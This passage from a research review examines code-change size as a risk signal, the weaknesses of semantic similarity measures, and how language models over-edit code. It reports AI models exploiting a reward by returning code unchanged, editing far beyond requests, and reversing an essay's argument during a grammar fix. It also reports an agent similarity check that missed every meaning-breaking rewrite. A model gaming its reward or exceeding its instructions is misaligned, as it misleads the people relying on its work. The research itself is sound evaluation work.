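Kurup and colleagues conclude that line counts are a noisy sign of risk and that code complexity is a much stronger one. Size was still useful on its own. Just over half the changes flagged by size alone were risky, compared with about one in 20 of those flagged at random. But size added nothing once the model included the structure of the code and the type of change.

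This seems to conflict with the results of Zhou and colleagues, where the number of added lines alone outperformed a 14-factor model. The way the two studies measured size may explain part of the difference. Kurup and colleagues averaged their figures over the files in a commit, so a commit that adds two lines to each of 50 files could look like a two-line change. The labels also differ. The open-source studies attribute each defect to whichever change last touched the repaired lines, which makes large changes more likely to be blamed, while Prime Video's engineers worked out what had caused each incident.

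The Prime Video result has its own weaknesses. It rests on only 149 risky changes, all from the 40 software packages with the most changes linked to incidents. The structural features describe the whole file as well as the change, so the model may partly have learned to recognise troublesome files. There is good reason to flag even a one-line change to such a file.

### Large changes that do no harm

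The largest changes to a program often don't affect what it does. Renaming a function that is used on 2,000 lines changes at least 2,001 lines, counting its definition, but the program behaves exactly as before. Updating comments doesn't change its behavior either, since comments are notes for human readers.

*The Need for a Fine-grained approach in Just-in-Time Defect Prediction* (Ng and Cheng, 2021) describes a commit to Trac, an open-source tool for managing software projects, that touched 83 files, added 646 lines and deleted 34, but only added copyright notices and updated the year. A model that relies on line counts would lead reviewers to check all 680 lines, even though there are no defects in them to find.

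Another Trac commit shows why reviewers can't just approve such changes without checking them. Its author described it as moving some code into separate files and generally cleaning up. It touched 20 files, added 711 lines and deleted 673. Ng and Cheng traced 23 bug fixes from the following years back to it. Both commits sounded like housekeeping, and the harmful one touched about a quarter as many files as the other.

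Even reformatting can change what a program does, depending on the language. In C, indentation has no effect, which is why Apple's duplicated line could look as if it depended on a condition when it didn't. In Python, indentation decides which statements a condition controls, so adding four spaces to a line can change when it runs.

Meta has built a system that approves some code changes without a human reviewer, judging them partly by what they do. Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*. A language model reads each change and looks for types it can treat as safe, including formatting, comments, the removal of unused code, and refactoring (reorganising code without changing its behaviour). Adams and colleagues point out that this lets the system approve large but trivial changes that simpler checks would flag as risky.

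Some automated changes skip even this step. If a program rewrites code by a fixed rule, such as replacing every call to an old function with a call to a new one, engineers check the rule once and then accept every change it makes. This is sensible because a reviewer can learn very little from the size of the result. A correct rule is as safe in 5,000 places as in five, but a mistake in the rule would be repeated in every one.

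The system has reviewed 535,290 changes and put 331,720 of them into use. The changes it reviewed caused production incidents at one-fiftieth the rate of other changes, and developers had to undo them a third as often. These figures show that a company can identify a very large group of low-risk changes, but not that automatic review makes code safer, because the system picks changes that already look safe. Size plays some part in identifying them, since the system's risk score grew out of the model that Abreu and colleagues describe, but the system also takes into account what the change does, who or what wrote it and how similar changes turned out.

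### How likely a fault is, and how bad

The expected harm from a change depends on two quantities. If F is the event that the change introduces a fault, and h is the harm, then

E[h] = P(F) × E[h | F]

The expected harm of a code change is the probability that it introduces a fault multiplied by the average harm if it does. Suppose a one-line change has a 4 percent chance of introducing a fault and a 500-line change has a 50 percent chance. If their faults are equally harmful on average, the larger change has 12.5 times the expected harm. But if the single line is part of a security check, and a fault there does 100 times as much harm on average as one in the larger change, the one-line change has eight times the expected harm.

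Nearly all the evidence that the size of a change matters concerns P(F). Purushothaman and Perry counted errors without grading them. Kamei and colleagues gave every defect the same weight because the severity labels were unreliable. People who report bugs often label equally serious problems differently.

The incident studies come closer to measuring harm, since they count only faults that caused serious trouble. But they don't separate how often changes contain faults from how bad those faults are. If large changes cause more incidents, they may contain more faults, worse faults, or both. Liu, Jabre and colleagues (2026), in *A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes*, asked experts to mark the lines responsible for a set of outages. Ten lines made up 7.6 percent of one of these changes on average, so a typical one had about 130 changed lines. Without the same figure for harmless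 changes, this doesn't show that outages come from unusually large changes, let alone that larger changes cause worse outages.

Severity may not grow much with the size of a change, because the damage depends on what the faulty line controls. Apple's duplicated line would have been a minor nuisance in code that draws a menu. Meta's model accounts for this separately by including whether a file belongs to a critical service. How carefully developers check a change may matter too. If they skip tests and inspections for one-line changes, as Purushothaman and Perry report, a serious fault in a small change is more likely to reach users than the same fault in a large one.

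A fault can also take years to appear. Ng and Cheng describe a Trac commit from October 2005 that added 14 lines and deleted 13 to fix one bug, but introduced another, which developers repaired in May 2010. A study ending in 2009 would have counted that commit as harmless.

The size of a code change is a moderately good guide to whether it contains a fault, but there is little evidence that size predicts how bad the fault will be. Making smaller changes can still be worthwhile for a team that wants fewer bugs, but a change's small size is a weak reason to leave it unchecked when the code is critical.

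### Changes by people who meant no harm

Apart from the Linux intruder, nearly everyone in these records was presumably trying to make the software work. Their one-line changes were mostly harmless partly because they were meant to help, and because other people and automatic tests checked many of them. The 4 percent from the telephone switch is an error rate for careful professionals on a system that had to be highly reliable, not the chance that an arbitrary one-line edit will do damage.

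AI agents are also writing more of the code. Adams and colleagues report that the number of changes per developer at Meta rose by 51 percent in a year, and that AI agents account for more than 80 percent of the increase. Over the same period, the number of significant lines in an average change by a human developer roughly doubled. Error rates from two decades of human programming may not apply to code written by language models, especially since models can edit differently from people, for example by changing more than a task requires.

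An error rate for honest work is also no guide to edits that someone selects for their effect, as the Linux intruder did.

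## Do measures built to follow meaning do better?

Some measures built to follow meaning detect reversals much better than edit distance does, but several popular ones do no better than counting shared words.

### Scoring a pair of texts

*Micro Operational Robustness of LLMs on Code Generation* (2026) distinguishes edit distance from measures that compare embeddings, and from models that read two texts together and output a score. Four methods are common:

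- Embedding similarity uses a model that turns each text into a long list of numbers, its embedding. The score is usually the cosine of the angle between the two lists, treated as arrows, and it is 1 if they point the same way.
- BERTScore uses a language model to give every token its own list of numbers, which depends on the words around it. It pairs each token with the most similar token in the other text and averages the similarities.
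- An entailment check uses a model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. A bidirectional check runs the model both ways and keeps the lower score. "The valve is safe" follows from "The valve and the pump are safe", but not the other way round, so the lower score shows that something is missing.
- A prompted judge is a large language model that receives both texts, with instructions for rating how well the second preserves the meaning of the first.

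BERTScore matches each word in one text to the most similar word in the other, then averages the similarities. If someone changes "must" to "may" in a clause of 28 different words, the other 27 still match nearly perfectly. Even if "may" matches "must" at only 0.5, the average is 27.5/28, or about 0.98. Embedding similarity has a related weakness because an embedding reflects a text's topic and style as well as its claims, and reversing a claim leaves the topic and style unchanged.

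### Changing the law with one word

*LEXFLIP* (Baral, 2026) tested all four methods on 373 edited clauses from two Quebec laws on car insurance and road safety. Each edit changed the clause's legal force, for example by turning "must" into "may", swapping the insurer and the insured, or multiplying an amount by ten. The average token overlap with the original was 0.93, the same as changing one word in a clause of 28 distinct words (27 shared words out of 29 in total).

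Raw scores are hard to compare, because one measure may give unrelated texts 0.7 and another 0.1. Baral therefore calculates how much of its own range each measure uses on the edit:

margin = (m(s, s) − m(s, s′)) / (m(s, s) − m(s, u))

Here m is the score for a pair of texts, s is the original clause, s′ is the edited clause and u is an unrelated clause from the same laws. The margin is 0 if the measure scores the edited clause as identical to the original, and 1 if it scores the edited clause as unrelated.

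Changing "must" to "may" in a clause such as "a driver must report an accident" removes a duty. The prompted judge gave edits of this kind an average score of 4.72 out of 10. It gave identical clauses 10 and unrelated ones 1.06, so the margin is (10 − 4.72)/(10 − 1.06), or 0.59. For edits from "may" to "must", the average was 8.02 and the margin only 0.22. Both kinds of edit change what the law requires, but the judge penalized removing a duty much more than adding one.

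The table gives averages over all 373 edits, with each measure's scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1. For embeddings and BERTScore, it shows the versions with the highest and lowest margins among the seven Baral tested.

| Measure | Identical | Edited | Unrelated | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bidirectional entailment | 0.784 | 0.265 | 0.010 | 0.670 |
| Prompted judge | 1.000 | 0.632 | 0.006 | 0.370 |
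| Token overlap | 1.000 | 0.928 | 0.089 | 0.079 |
| Embedding similarity (LaBSE) | 1.000 | 0.972 | 0.292 | 0.039 |
| BERTScore (CamemBERTv2) | 1.000 | 0.982 | 0.193 | 0.022 |

Plain token overlap changed more in response to the edits than any of the seven measures did. All seven ranked the original clause above the edited one every time, but a drop of 2 to 4 percent of the range is easy to mistake for the ordinary differences between faithful rewrites.

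The entailment model did best, but it would have failed a check developers often use, which requires a measure to give two identical texts the maximum score. The model reached 99 percent certainty on only 1.3 percent of identical pairs, while embeddings and BERTScore always pass because identical texts produce identical numbers.

The judge's result depends heavily on its instructions. Under a detailed rubric that deducts one point per legal error, a reversal loses only one point. When Baral replaced the rubric with a bare instruction, the margin rose from 0.42 to 0.69, slightly above the margin for entailment.

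Agreement with human ratings is a poor guide to whether a measure detects reversals. Baral also used 297 insurance clauses that a language model had simplified and five law students had rated for legal accuracy. The difference in length between the original and simplified clauses correlated at 0.64 with the students' average rating, compared with 0.48 for the best embedding or BERTScore measure and 0.40 for entailment. The most common error was omission, which shortens the text. But comparing lengths can't distinguish "must" from "may", and the length measure's margin on the edited laws was 0.011, the lowest of all.

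The study's main gap is that it includes no faithful rewrites. A program that returned 1 for identical texts and 0 for all others would have a perfect margin of 1, even though it would reject every paraphrase. Baral acknowledges this, and adds that entailment models train on many contrasts of negation and quantity, so they may respond to the form of these edits rather than their legal effect. No lawyers rated the edits either, though few would dispute that "must" and "may" differ.

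### Similarity thresholds in agent software

Software for AI agents often compares two texts by embedding similarity and acts if the score crosses a fixed threshold. Frias (2026) audited several such checks in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*. One, used in a working system, was meant to raise an alarm if a rewrite changed the meaning of an instruction. Its threshold was a cosine similarity of 0.60.

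The check flagged none of the 56 edits that broke the meaning and none of the 15 faithful rewrites. When "withhold the study drug" became "administer the study drug", the pair still scored 0.96. The lowest score among the 56 was 0.83, well above the threshold for flagging an edit. A stricter threshold would hardly have helped, because the faithful rewrites scored between 0.87 and 0.99, well inside the range of the harmful edits.

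Frias traces the problem to the way people write. In one of the audit's collections, reversals shared about 0.72 of their tokens with the original, while faithful rewrites in fresh words shared about 0.06. A measure that follows wording will therefore rate the reversals as closer. This also makes it hard to find out whether a measure follows meaning at all, since wording and meaning vary together. To separate them, Frias used four versions of each instruction, along the lines of these for "Withhold the study drug from anyone with chest pain":

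| | Shares most words | Shares few words |
|---|---|---|
| Same decision | Withhold the trial drug from anyone with chest pain | Patients whose chest hurts must not receive the treatment |
| Opposite decision | Give the study drug to anyone with chest pain | Patients whose chest hurts should receive the treatment |

Comparing only the top right and bottom left cells repeats the natural pattern. Frias did this with nine set-ups of embedding models on two tasks, and in 13 of the 18 tests every reversal scored higher than every faithful rewrite. Comparing the rows within each column holds the wording constant. A version with the same decision then scored higher than one with the opposite decision 44 to 82 percent of the time, depending on the model and task. Guessing would give 50 percent. The hardest comparison was between complete reversals and paraphrases that both shared about 72 percent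 of their tokens with the original, and there the two strongest models were right 79 to 90 percent of the time.

Some embeddings contain information about whether an edit is harmful or faithful, but a single threshold can't make good use of it. The best threshold for pairs with similar wording typically differed by 0.26 from the best one for pairs with different wording. Frias added token overlap as a second input and predicted that this would work. But balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on harmful and faithful edits, was 75 percent on the collection used to tune the check and 53 percent on one written separately.

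An entailment model did no better in the audit. It separated harmful from faithful edits 83 percent of the time on the first collection and 53 percent on the separate one. This weakens the case for entailment from the Quebec laws, because Frias included faithful rewrites and Baral didn't. But the separate collection had only 10 faithful rewrites, and the 53 percent figure is compatible with a true rate between 36 and 71 percent.

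The other figures are also rough. Each cell of the design had only 10 pairs per task. One language model generated the pairs, mostly as short clinical or software instructions, and one person labelled them. Frias examined a single deployed system from end to end, so we can't use the 0 of 56 to estimate how such checks perform in general.

*On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (Rizwan, Haider and colleagues, 2026) found the same weakness with different data. Recent embedding models almost always separated a paraphrase from a sentence about a different person or place, but did poorly when the other sentence differed only in a colour, a size or who did what to whom. Rizwan and colleagues also had a language model write false summaries that reused the wording of the real ones. In 64 percent of cases, BERTScore rated the false summary at least as highly as the real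 one.

### Measures that follow what people see

For images, the best-known alternative to a pixel norm is LPIPS, short for Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity. It runs both images through a network trained to classify photographs and compares the network's internal activations, which respond to edges, textures and parts of objects. Ghazanfari, Garg and colleagues (2023), in *R-LPIPS*, give a formula that amounts to

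d(x, x′) = Σ_j (1/N_j) Σ_p ‖c_j ⊙ (a_(j,p)(x) − a_(j,p)(x′))‖²

where a_(j,p) is the list of activations in layer j at position p, and N_j is the number of positions in that layer. The weights c_j multiply the activations one by one (⊙), so that some features count more than others. Researchers set these weights with a collection of human choices, in which people saw a small image and two distorted copies and picked the copy closer to the original. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) puts the size of this collection at about 484,000 judgments.

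*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (2018), which introduced LPIPS, reported that deep features beat all earlier measures by large margins. On the collection's test images, LPIPS matches people's choices 69.8 percent of the time, compared with 63.2 percent for L_2. The gap is modest partly because people often disagree. Where everyone chose the same copy, LPIPS matches their choice 92.4 percent of the time, compared with 79.7 percent for L_2.

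Newer measures do somewhat better. *The Many Senses of Visual Similarity* (2026) compares them on the output of image-editing and 3D software. LPIPS matched people's choices 69.5 percent of the time, the later measure DreamSim 72.9 percent, and the language model GPT-5.4 77.9 percent. In *UniSlider* (2026), people judged which of two edits had changed an image more. DreamSim and a newer measure, TPIPS, matched their judgments best, followed by LPIPS.

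All these tests concern how similar two images look. If a small red traffic light turns green, a person may correctly say that the picture has hardly changed, and a measure that matched people perfectly would also score the change as small.

LPIPS relies on a neural network, so the attacks used on classifiers also work against it. In *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics*, Ghildyal and Liu (2023) took 12,227 cases in which everyone had chosen the same copy as closer to the original. They used the projected-gradient attack to alter that copy until the measure rated the other one as closer. No value could move by more than about 4/255, and the typical change to a copy that fooled LPIPS was about 1.3/255. The table, calculated from their counts, shows how often each measure agrees with people before and after an attack on its correct answers. SSIM is an older measure that compares brightness,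 contrast and structure in small patches, and DISTS is a learned measure designed to tolerate slight shifts and changes in texture.

| Measure | Agreement before attack | Agreement after attack |
|---|---|---|
| L_2 | 79.7% | 60.5% |
| SSIM | 80.8% | 37.5% |
| LPIPS | 92.4% | 20.4% |
| DISTS | 91.3% | 72.4% |

After the attack, LPIPS went from the best of the four measures to the worst. L_2 held up better because adding a change δ to an image can't alter its L_2 distance from another image by more than the L_2 norm of δ. In a neural network, by contrast, many tiny changes can add up to a large effect, as they do in attacks on classifiers. DISTS was the most accurate after the attack, so learned measures aren't necessarily fragile. But an attack that changed a single pixel flipped 67 percent of DISTS's correct answers.

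Ghildyal and Liu checked by eye that the changes were invisible rather than asking new participants. Their attack raises the measured difference between images that still look similar, which would help someone hide a copied photograph from a copyright filter. The experiment didn't test for the opposite error, a low score for an image that has visibly changed, which would matter more to anyone using LPIPS to limit harmful changes.

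Ghazanfari and colleagues changed no pixel value by more than 0.05 in a set of test photographs, yet pushed nearly all of them past an LPIPS distance of 0.5, which earlier work treats as a visible difference. Adversarial training, which developers also use to protect classifiers, helped only partly. On images with ordinary distortions such as blur, an attack lowered standard LPIPS's agreement with human judgments from 74.6 to 64.2 percent, and the retrained version's from 70.9 to 66.3 percent.

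### Weighting errors by their consequences

A measure of meaning can still weight a trivial error and a deadly one equally. Chang, Pham and colleagues (2026) tried to correct this for air traffic control in *Beyond Semantic Accuracy*. They had language models extract the instructions from 500 real radio messages, along with details such as the aircraft's callsign, the altitude and the runway. The usual score for this task, F1, counts every detail equally.

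Chang and colleagues asked 40 air traffic controllers in China, Singapore and India to rate, from 0 to 10, how serious it would be to get each type of detail wrong. Callsign, altitude and runway averaged about 8.8, radio frequency 3.9 and speed 2.6. They turned these ratings into weights: 1 for the top three, 0.8 for a heading, 0.5 for a condition such as "after passing RIVER", and 0.4 for frequency or speed. They gave the name of the control unit a weight of 0.2.

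They then compared two scores. In both, w_i is the weight of detail i, and m_i is 1 if the model got it right and 0 if not:

linear score = Σ w_i m_i / Σ w_i

geometric score = exp(Σ w_i log(ε + m_i) / Σ w_i), with ε = 0.00001

If the model misses a share q of the total weight, the linear score is 1 − q and the geometric score is approximately ε^q. A single serious miss therefore lowers the linear score only by its share of the weight, but brings the geometric score close to zero.

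In one published example, a controller tells an aircraft to descend to flight level 240, about 24,000 feet, and the model extracts 250, which is 1,000 feet higher. The linear score is 0.68, so the altitude carried about 32 percent of the weight. The geometric score, which is 0.00001 raised to the power of that weight before rounding, is 0.02. If the model instead writes "Singapore tower" for "Singapore ground", which is also a one-word error, the linear score is 0.92 and the geometric score is 0.39.

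Five controllers rated each of 200 model outputs for how well it preserved the instruction's operational meaning. The geometric score had a correlation of 0.68 with their ratings, the linear score 0.59 and plain F1 0.44. Squaring these correlations shows that the geometric score accounts for about 46 percent of the variation in the ratings and F1 for about 19 percent. More than half of this clear improvement is already present in the linear score, which uses weights but not the collapse.

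GPT-5.4 scored 0.74 by F1 and 0.54 by the geometric score. Chang and colleagues see such gaps as evidence that ordinary scores overstate reliability. The correlations with controllers' ratings are better evidence, because a harsher formula gives lower scores whether or not the model is dangerous. The formula also ignores the size of an error, so errors of 1,000 feet and 10,000 feet both set m_i to 0. Although ε is small, its value noticeably affects scores. If it were 0.001 instead of 0.00001, confusing tower and ground would score about 0.58, though Chang and colleagues report that the models' ranking didn't depend on this choice.

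### Comparing what programs do

Programs are easier to compare by meaning than sentences, because anyone can run them and see what they do. Suppose a programmer changes "age >= 18" to "age > 18". Both versions pass a test suite that tries only ages 10 and 30. Comparing their outputs for every age from 0 to 120 shows one difference, at 18. Their syntax trees, which represent programs as nested operations, differ in a single node.

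Running more tests finds different errors than comparing a patch directly with a human programmer's. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) presents PatchDiff, a tool that generates tests on which two patches behave differently. The paper examines 877 patches that three AI systems wrote for real problems in Python projects and that had passed the benchmark's own tests. According to *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), running all the tests written by the projects' developers showed that 68 of the patches were wrong. PatchDiff found that 260 behaved differently from the human programmer's patch, and 215 of those had passed the fuller tests.

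But a patch that behaves differently from the human patch isn't necessarily wrong. When the researchers examined 77 of the suspicious patches by hand, they judged 22 incorrect and 4 correct, and couldn't decide about the other 51. The human patch may have changed something by accident, or the problem description may not cover the case where the two patches differ.

Syntax-tree distance counts the fewest nodes that someone must insert, delete or relabel to turn one tree into another. It ignores layout, so reformatting a C program costs nothing, but it can't tell whether an altered node matters. *Residual Risk Assessment in Benign Code* (2026) compares functions that contain a security flaw with their repaired versions, using

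similarity = 1 − (tree distance in the edited region) / (size of the larger tree)

The median similarity was 0.93 and the median token overlap was 0.97, so a vulnerable function and a safe one look almost the same by either measure.

Static measures, which don't run the code, still have some value when a correct solution is available for comparison. Gruzinov, Sycheva and colleagues (2025), in *Excision Score*, had nine language models repair 984 faulty programs and checked which measures predicted whether a repair would pass its tests. Edit-distance similarity to the correct solution correlated with passing at about 0.51. CodeBLEU, which takes syntax into account, did no better, at about 0.50. Their own measure, which first removes everything the faulty program, the repair and the correct solution share, reached 0.64.

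Shared text explains much of the difference. When Gruzinov and colleagues added 2,000 to 3,000 characters of identical filler to the start of all three versions, the correlation for edit distance fell to about 0.40, while their measure was unaffected. On a second collection, where the expected edits were larger, no measure was significantly better than the others.

Running tests takes more time and computing power. Gruzinov and colleagues cite one team that needed two days to evaluate a model on about 300 repair tasks, though another got through 500 in an hour on powerful hardware. Tests also require code that runs, and unfinished programs often don't.

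### What the better measures need

Each improvement on edit distance depends on information that someone must supply. Tests require someone to decide what the program should do. The 51 undecided patches show how often that decision is missing, even for software with a detailed problem report and a working repair.

Expert weights take time to collect and may not suit another setting. Chang, Guleria and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Oriented Evaluation of Language Understanding Systems for Air Traffic Control*, had earlier surveyed five tower controllers in Beijing about instructions to aircraft on the ground. Those ratings led to a weight of 0.95 for conditions, nearly as high as for callsigns, while the later survey of 40 controllers led to 0.5. Both may be right, since a condition on the ground can be all that keeps an aircraft off an active runway. Experts who rate the same texts can also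 disagree. Of the five law students who rated the insurance clauses, three averaged 7.6 out of 10 and the other two 4.3, so a measure that matches the overall average matches neither group.

Embeddings, entailment checks, prompted judges and LPIPS need no new experts for each task, but they all rely on models that make mistakes, and an attacker can search for those mistakes. An attacker can't trick a correct program into miscounting edits, but an edit limit is easier to get around, because deleting the word "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning while staying within the limit.

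## What happens when models are told or trained to make small edits?

When a language model repairs a program, it often changes far more code than the repair needs. Zhu and colleagues call this over-editing. Their 400 damaged Python functions are well suited to measuring it because undoing the damage is a known minimal repair for each one.

The functions are short, about 10 lines and 110 tokens on average. Let C be the damaged function, G the reference repair and M the model's repair. The distance d between two versions is their edit distance in tokens, ignoring comments and layout, divided by the number of tokens in the longer one. The excess distance is then

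E = d(M, C) − d(G, C)

which is zero if the model changes exactly as much code as the reference repair does. Suppose a function of 100 tokens needs one token changed, and a model changes 21 without altering the length. The excess distance is 0.21 − 0.01, or 0.20. That is close to the average of 0.195 that Zhu and colleagues found across 50 set-ups (various models, with and without extended reasoning) when they simply asked for a fix. The average covers only repairs that passed the tests.

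One function had an off-by-one error that changing one line would fix. GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and added 60, which checked the inputs, converted data types, handled missing values and resampled a curve. Its version and the one-line fix pass the same five tests. Other models made smaller edits to the same function. Among the models whose five attempts all passed, the median number of added lines ranged from 2 to 60.

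Weak coding ability doesn't explain over-editing. Claude Opus 4.7 repaired 91.8 percent of the functions with an average excess of 0.070, while GPT-5.5 at a high reasoning setting repaired 82.3 percent with an average excess of 0.299. Extended reasoning reduced over-editing in some models and increased it in others, and larger models didn't reliably over-edit less than smaller ones.

### What the extra code does

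Extra code can change what a function does even if the tests still pass. In one case, GPT-5.5 fixed a bug in a function that was supposed to write each measurement to a file as a separate record on its own line. It also made the function collect the measurements and write them as a single list, which could cause another program that reads the file line by line to fail.

Zhu and colleagues had GPT-5.5 look for such changes in 8,195 passing repairs by five models, without telling it which model wrote each repair. The table shows the share of repairs that altered a function's outputs or side effects.

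| Excess distance | Passing repairs | Altered outputs or side effects |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or less | 2,644 | 1.6% |
| Up to 0.1 | 1,432 | 17.9% |
| 0.1 to 0.3 | 2,083 | 29.3% |
| 0.3 to 0.5 | 1,506 | 32.9% |
| 0.5 or more | 530 | 36.4% |

Repairs no larger than necessary almost never altered anything else, while about a third of the largest ones did, which is evidence in favour of edit distance. Most of this increase occurs at small excesses, so an excess of 0.5 is not much more worrying than one of 0.2.

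The labels behind these counts are uncertain. Five models that labelled a sample of repairs agreed only moderately on this category. GPT-5.5 also saw the minimal repair next to each model's repair, so a large difference between them may have made it more likely to apply the label. Some of the altered outputs may also have been ones nobody relied on.

### Asking for a smaller edit

Asking models to preserve the original code reduces over-editing. When Zhu and colleagues added "but keep as much of the original code as possible" to the request, excess distance fell in all 50 set-ups, and the average dropped from 0.195 to 0.131. GPT-5.5's excess nearly halved, from 0.299 to 0.159, while Claude Opus 4.7's was already low and barely changed.

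The average pass rate also rose by 2.3 percentage points, or about nine more functions out of 400. One likely reason is that a model can't break working code that it leaves alone. But the added words also hint that the existing code is mostly right, which is true of every function in this collection. If a program needed a redesign, the same words might lead a model to patch code it should replace.

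Stricter instructions reduced the edits further. The table shows results for the model Qwen3-14B.

| Added instruction | Functions repaired | Average excess distance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.0% | 0.123 |
| Keep as much of the original as possible | 80.3% | 0.074 |
| Find the bug, then fix it | 81.3% | 0.050 |
| Make the smallest possible patch | 80.8% | 0.035 |
| Edit no more than three lines | 79.3% | 0.024 |

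Of the four instructions, the three-line limit produced the smallest edits but the fewest repairs, although the differences amount to only a few functions. The limit was unusually easy to meet, since no reference repair touches more than two lines. A real bug may need changes in ten places, and a model that obeyed a three-line limit would leave it unfixed.

### Tidy patches and correct patches

Zhu and colleagues had three developers compare pairs of repairs that passed the tests, and the majority nearly always preferred the one with the lower excess distance. A measure of how complicated the code had become matched their choices only 72.7 percent of the time on ease of review and 69.2 percent on faithfulness to the original. In a separate check of 100 large passing repairs, a reviewer found unnecessary edits in 79, judged 17 to be reasonable alternative fixes and couldn't decide about 4.

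Edit distance is therefore a very good measure of how tidy a working repair is, but it can't show whether a repair works. If a model returns the damaged function unchanged, d(M, C) is zero and the excess distance is −d(G, C), about −0.017 on average. This score is better than the reference repair's, even though the bug remains. Zhu and colleagues avoid the problem by leaving failed repairs out of their averages.

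Measuring the distance from the correct program doesn't help either. In half the tasks, the broken function differs from the working one by a single token, the smallest possible difference between two programs. GPT-5.4's repair adds 60 lines, so it is much further away, but it passes every test. Anyone who picked the version closest to the correct program would choose the broken function over the repair.

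A team can still make good use of edit distance if it runs thorough tests first and then chooses the smallest patch that passes.

### Training a model to repair precisely

Instructions have to be repeated with every request, so Zhu and colleagues also tried to train the habit into a small model, Qwen3-4B. They damaged 4,141 programs in one to ten places each and compared four methods:

- Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to copy the reference repairs.
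- Rejection sampling has the model write eight repairs of each program, and trains it on the three smallest that pass.
- Preference optimisation trains it to favour the smallest passing repair over the largest.
- Reinforcement learning has the model attempt each repair 16 times and rewards the attempts that pass with few edits.

They then tested the trained models on the kinds of bug used in training and on 20 new kinds. The last column gives scores on LiveCodeBench, a general test of programming, where the model scored 32.6 percent before this training.

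| Method | Repaired, familiar bugs | Repaired, new bugs | Excess distance, new bugs | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 93.2% | 45.8% | −0.008 | 17.7% |
| Rejection sampling | 78.2% | 78.0% | 0.107 | 25.7% |
| Preference optimisation | 75.2% | 78.7% | 0.092 | 28.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 80.2% | 78.2% | 0.050 | 33.2% |

Supervised fine-tuning produced the smallest edits and by far the worst repairs of new bugs. The model had apparently learned to undo particular kinds of damage rather than to repair code with few changes. Anyone who judged the four models by edit size alone would have chosen this one. Reinforcement learning kept edits small without worsening repairs or general skill.

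In reinforcement learning, a failed repair gets a reward of −0.2 and a passing one gets 0.1 − E, where E is its excess. All failed repairs score the same, so a model gains nothing by making a smaller edit that leaves the bug in place. But a working repair with an excess above 0.3 scores less than a failed one. GPT-5.5's average excess is 0.299, so a working repair with that excess would score almost the same as a failed one.

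When the reward counted only correctness, the trained model repaired 73.5 percent of the functions, with an excess of 0.189. Adding the edit penalty improved both figures, partly because the tasks were made so that the right answer was always a tiny edit, and penalizing larger edits steered the model towards it.

Defects4J, a collection of real bugs from Java projects, is a harder test. Reinforcement learning cut the model's average edit on it from 51.9 to 35.3 tokens, even though this training included no Java. The model did not get better at fixing the bugs: its success rate went from 7.4 to 7.0 percent.

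An earlier repair system, AdaPatcher, first locates the bug and then uses a form of preference training that favours small changes. Zhu and colleagues applied that training to the same model without the bug-locating step. The trained model repaired 71.8 percent of the functions with new bugs, with an excess of 0.064, both slightly worse than the results from reinforcement learning.

### Code written by another model

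The size of an edit also depends on who wrote the code. Zhong, Thimmaiah and colleagues (2026), in *CROCODIL*, took functions from real Rust projects and had five models write their own versions from a description. They kept the versions that passed the tests. Each model then made the same requested change to its own versions and to the other four models' versions.

For each task, the researchers rescaled the edit distances so that the smallest edit by any of the five models scored 0 and the largest scored 1. Qwen3.5 averaged 0.24 on its own code and between 0.27 and 0.38 on code by the others. The four models with downloadable weights made smaller edits to their own code in 14 of 16 comparisons, though only seven of these differences were statistically significant. Claude Haiku 4.5 showed no such pattern. The models also succeeded in writing different sets of functions, with between 79 and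 603 usable tasks per model, so differences between the tasks may explain some of the gap.

Zhong and colleagues suspect that models rewrite unfamiliar code in their own style. In one example, Olmo3 7B renamed a variable from "tmp_dir" to "td" while making an unrelated change. The renaming is harmless but gives a reviewer more to read.

Strictly instructing Olmo3 7B to change only what was necessary didn't reliably make its edits smaller. Its average edit was slightly smaller on code written by three of the models and larger on code written by the other two. Olmo3 7B is a small model that failed most of the tasks anyway, so this result doesn't conflict much with the larger study of Python repairs, where such instructions worked.

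Training worked better. Zhong and colleagues gave Olmo3 7B a reward equal to the product of two scores:

similarity = 1 / (1 + 0.33 × D_m / D_h)

execution = 0.2 × b + 0.4 × p_old + 0.4 × p_new

D_m is the size of the model's edit and D_h the size of the human developer's, where D = (changed characters + 1) × (changed lines + 1). In the execution score, b is 1 if the code compiles and 0 if not, p_old is the share of previously passing tests that still pass, and p_new is the share of previously failing tests that now pass.

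The training at least halved the average size of edits to code written by most of the models. On Haiku's code, the share of edits that passed every test rose from 12.4 to 20.9 percent. The untrained model often failed because it added things nobody had asked for, such as an invented data type that stopped the program from compiling.

But the trained model returned the function unchanged in about 20 percent of tasks, which Zhong and colleagues attribute to the similarity score. Under the reward formula, an unchanged function can earn more than a correct edit. If the unchanged function compiles, passes all its old tests and fails all the new ones, its execution score is 0.6 and its similarity score is almost 1, so its reward is about 0.60. A fully correct edit that changes one and a half times as many characters and lines as the developer's has an execution score of 1 and a similarity score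 of about 0.57, so its reward is about 0.57.

The trained model also stopped too early on some tasks. In one case, it was asked to replace an error type throughout a function but kept the old type, while the untrained model made the replacement correctly.

### When a grammar correction changes the argument

Prose has no test suite, so a model can change an essay's argument without any visible failure. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) used 86 essays on self-driving cars that students wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT. Each student had revised their essay after receiving comments from an expert. The researchers gave the same drafts and comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku, with instructions ranging from making a general revision to correcting only the grammar.

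One student argued that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons", so America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars. Asked to correct the grammar, Claude Haiku wrote that "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits". This change takes two word substitutions and one deletion, but it reverses the student's reason, which now contradicts the conclusion. The model also removed "perhaps" and added that the country would be ready once it could introduce the cars efficiently.

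A general revision by GPT-5 mini damaged a student's argument mainly by leaving things out. The student had listed four objections to self-driving cars before concluding in favour of the cars. The revision reduced these objections to a remark that the technology was imperfect and needed development and regulation.

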